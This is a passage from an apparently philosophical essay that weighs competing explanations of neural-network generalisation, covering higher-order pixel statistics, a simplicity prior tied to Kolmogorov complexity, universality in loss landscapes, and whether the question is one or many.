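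Relationships among three or more pixels are more promising, and Batterman and Woodward put most weight on these. They turned the MNIST images black and white and calculated, for each digit, how often pixels in a given arrangement were all white. They found digits such as 4 and 7 easier to tell apart in plots for three pixels than in plots for two, but did not measure a classification error. They also cite experiments by Refinetti and colleagues with altered copies of CIFAR that keep only some of the original statistics. The networks seemed to learn averages and pairwise relationships first and more complicated relationships later.

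This part of the account correctly separates some easy tasks from hard ones. If the labels are random, the relationships among pixels are the same in every class apart from chance, so a network has nothing useful to learn. The account also fits the difficulty of parity, because the two classes differ only in a statistic that involves every bit.

Batterman and Woodward's account explains less about why networks beat other learners. A 28-by-28 image has about 80 million groups of three pixels, and a kernel method can use such groups too. The account doesn't explain why networks would be better at learning from 50,000 images which groups are useful.

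A referee raised another objection to Batterman and Woodward's account. If a network is biased towards functions that suit images, one could describe this bias as a restriction on the functions it can effectively learn, without specifically mentioning the data. Batterman and Woodward reply that this is sometimes possible, but that the same network, with the same bias, generalises on real labels and fails to on random ones. Only the data differ between the two cases. This is a good reply, and it supports the premise that an answer must cover both the network and the data.

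They expect networks to struggle when data lack these structures, as tabular data often do. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this kind of work something of a retreat, because it studies each domain separately instead of seeking one general principle. But the no-free-lunch theorems give no reason to expect a single principle for all data.

### Skalse's answer

Skalse's explanation requires real-world problems to follow a distribution similar to the Solomonoff prior, in which a function whose shortest program has K bits gets a probability of roughly 2⁻ᴷ. He acknowledges that this is "an assumption about the real world" that mathematics can't establish. Since he thinks networks also favour functions with short programs, he considers the question largely answered.

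This has some merit, because every explanation of successful prediction must assume something about the world, and many people already believe that simple patterns are more common than complicated ones. Skalse also says that an explanation must show how networks' inductive bias matches human expectations, which he thinks mostly track computational complexity. Since people choose the problems and often the labels, such a match would help explain why networks do well on these problems.

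Taken literally, though, the assumption can make problems that networks can't learn more common than ones they can. Suppose the shortest program for parity has 100 bits and the shortest one for a particular way of recognising digits has 8,000. Parity would then be 2⁷⁹⁰⁰ times as likely to occur as the digit function, but gradient descent can learn the digit function and not parity. Skalse says that he used Kolmogorov complexity loosely, and that networks' biases mostly correlate with it "for typical problems", but defining which problems are typical is much the same task as defining natural data.

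His answer explains why a network does far better than a learner that chooses at random among the functions that fit the training data. It is less useful for explaining why a network beats a decision tree on photographs and sometimes loses to one on tables, since the labels are compressible in both cases.

### Hoogland's hope for a universal class

Hoogland looks for the missing fact about networks in the shape of the loss. He compares networks with physical systems near a critical point, whose shared behaviour physicists call universality. In physics, and in the theory of large random matrices, symmetries determine which systems belong to the same class. If the same were true of learning, one could identify a network's class from its symmetries. Hoogland worries that studying the whole parameter-function map could be a distraction.

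The loss depends on both the data and the network, so its shape might describe how well the two match, and not only the learner's inductive bias. This is an advantage over a theory of the map alone. But nobody has yet identified such a class or shown that its members generalise well.

Universality in physics also covers only some quantities. Two materials can follow the same power law near their critical points and still have very different critical temperatures. Similarly, two networks might improve at the same rate as data grows but have very different errors on any given dataset. A theory that ignored differences like the one between the small Inception network and the fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 would leave out much of what the second question is about.

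### One question or many?

Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss a mistake that the philosopher Elliott Sober found in David Hume's argument about induction. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one. Similarly, every success of a neural network requires some match with the data, but the match may differ from case to case. A convolutional network benefits from local patterns that can appear anywhere in a photograph, but that can't explain why a fully connected network does well on a table of customer records.

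A 2022 result by Ohad Shamir, which Sterkenburg and colleagues quote, also suggests that there are many questions. It indicates that being able to interpolate harmlessly on one problem can prevent a learner from doing so on others.

On the other side, transformers work well on both text and images, and Goldblum and colleagues trained convolutional networks that learned from tables whose columns had no spatial arrangement. Batterman and Woodward think their account probably extends beyond images, though they offer little evidence for other domains.

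The second question is a single question only if one theory can predict the results for many combinations of network and data. Ten architectures and 20 kinds of data make 200 combinations. If each needed its own explanation, there would be 200 questions. If researchers could measure the inductive bias of each architecture and the structure of each kind of data on a common scale, 30 measurements might be enough to predict all 200 results.

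The answer may also depend on the size of the difference being explained. A shared preference for compressible functions could explain why very different networks all beat guessing on photographs and tabular data. But explaining why one network makes a third as many errors as another on the same photographs requires knowing something about photographs.
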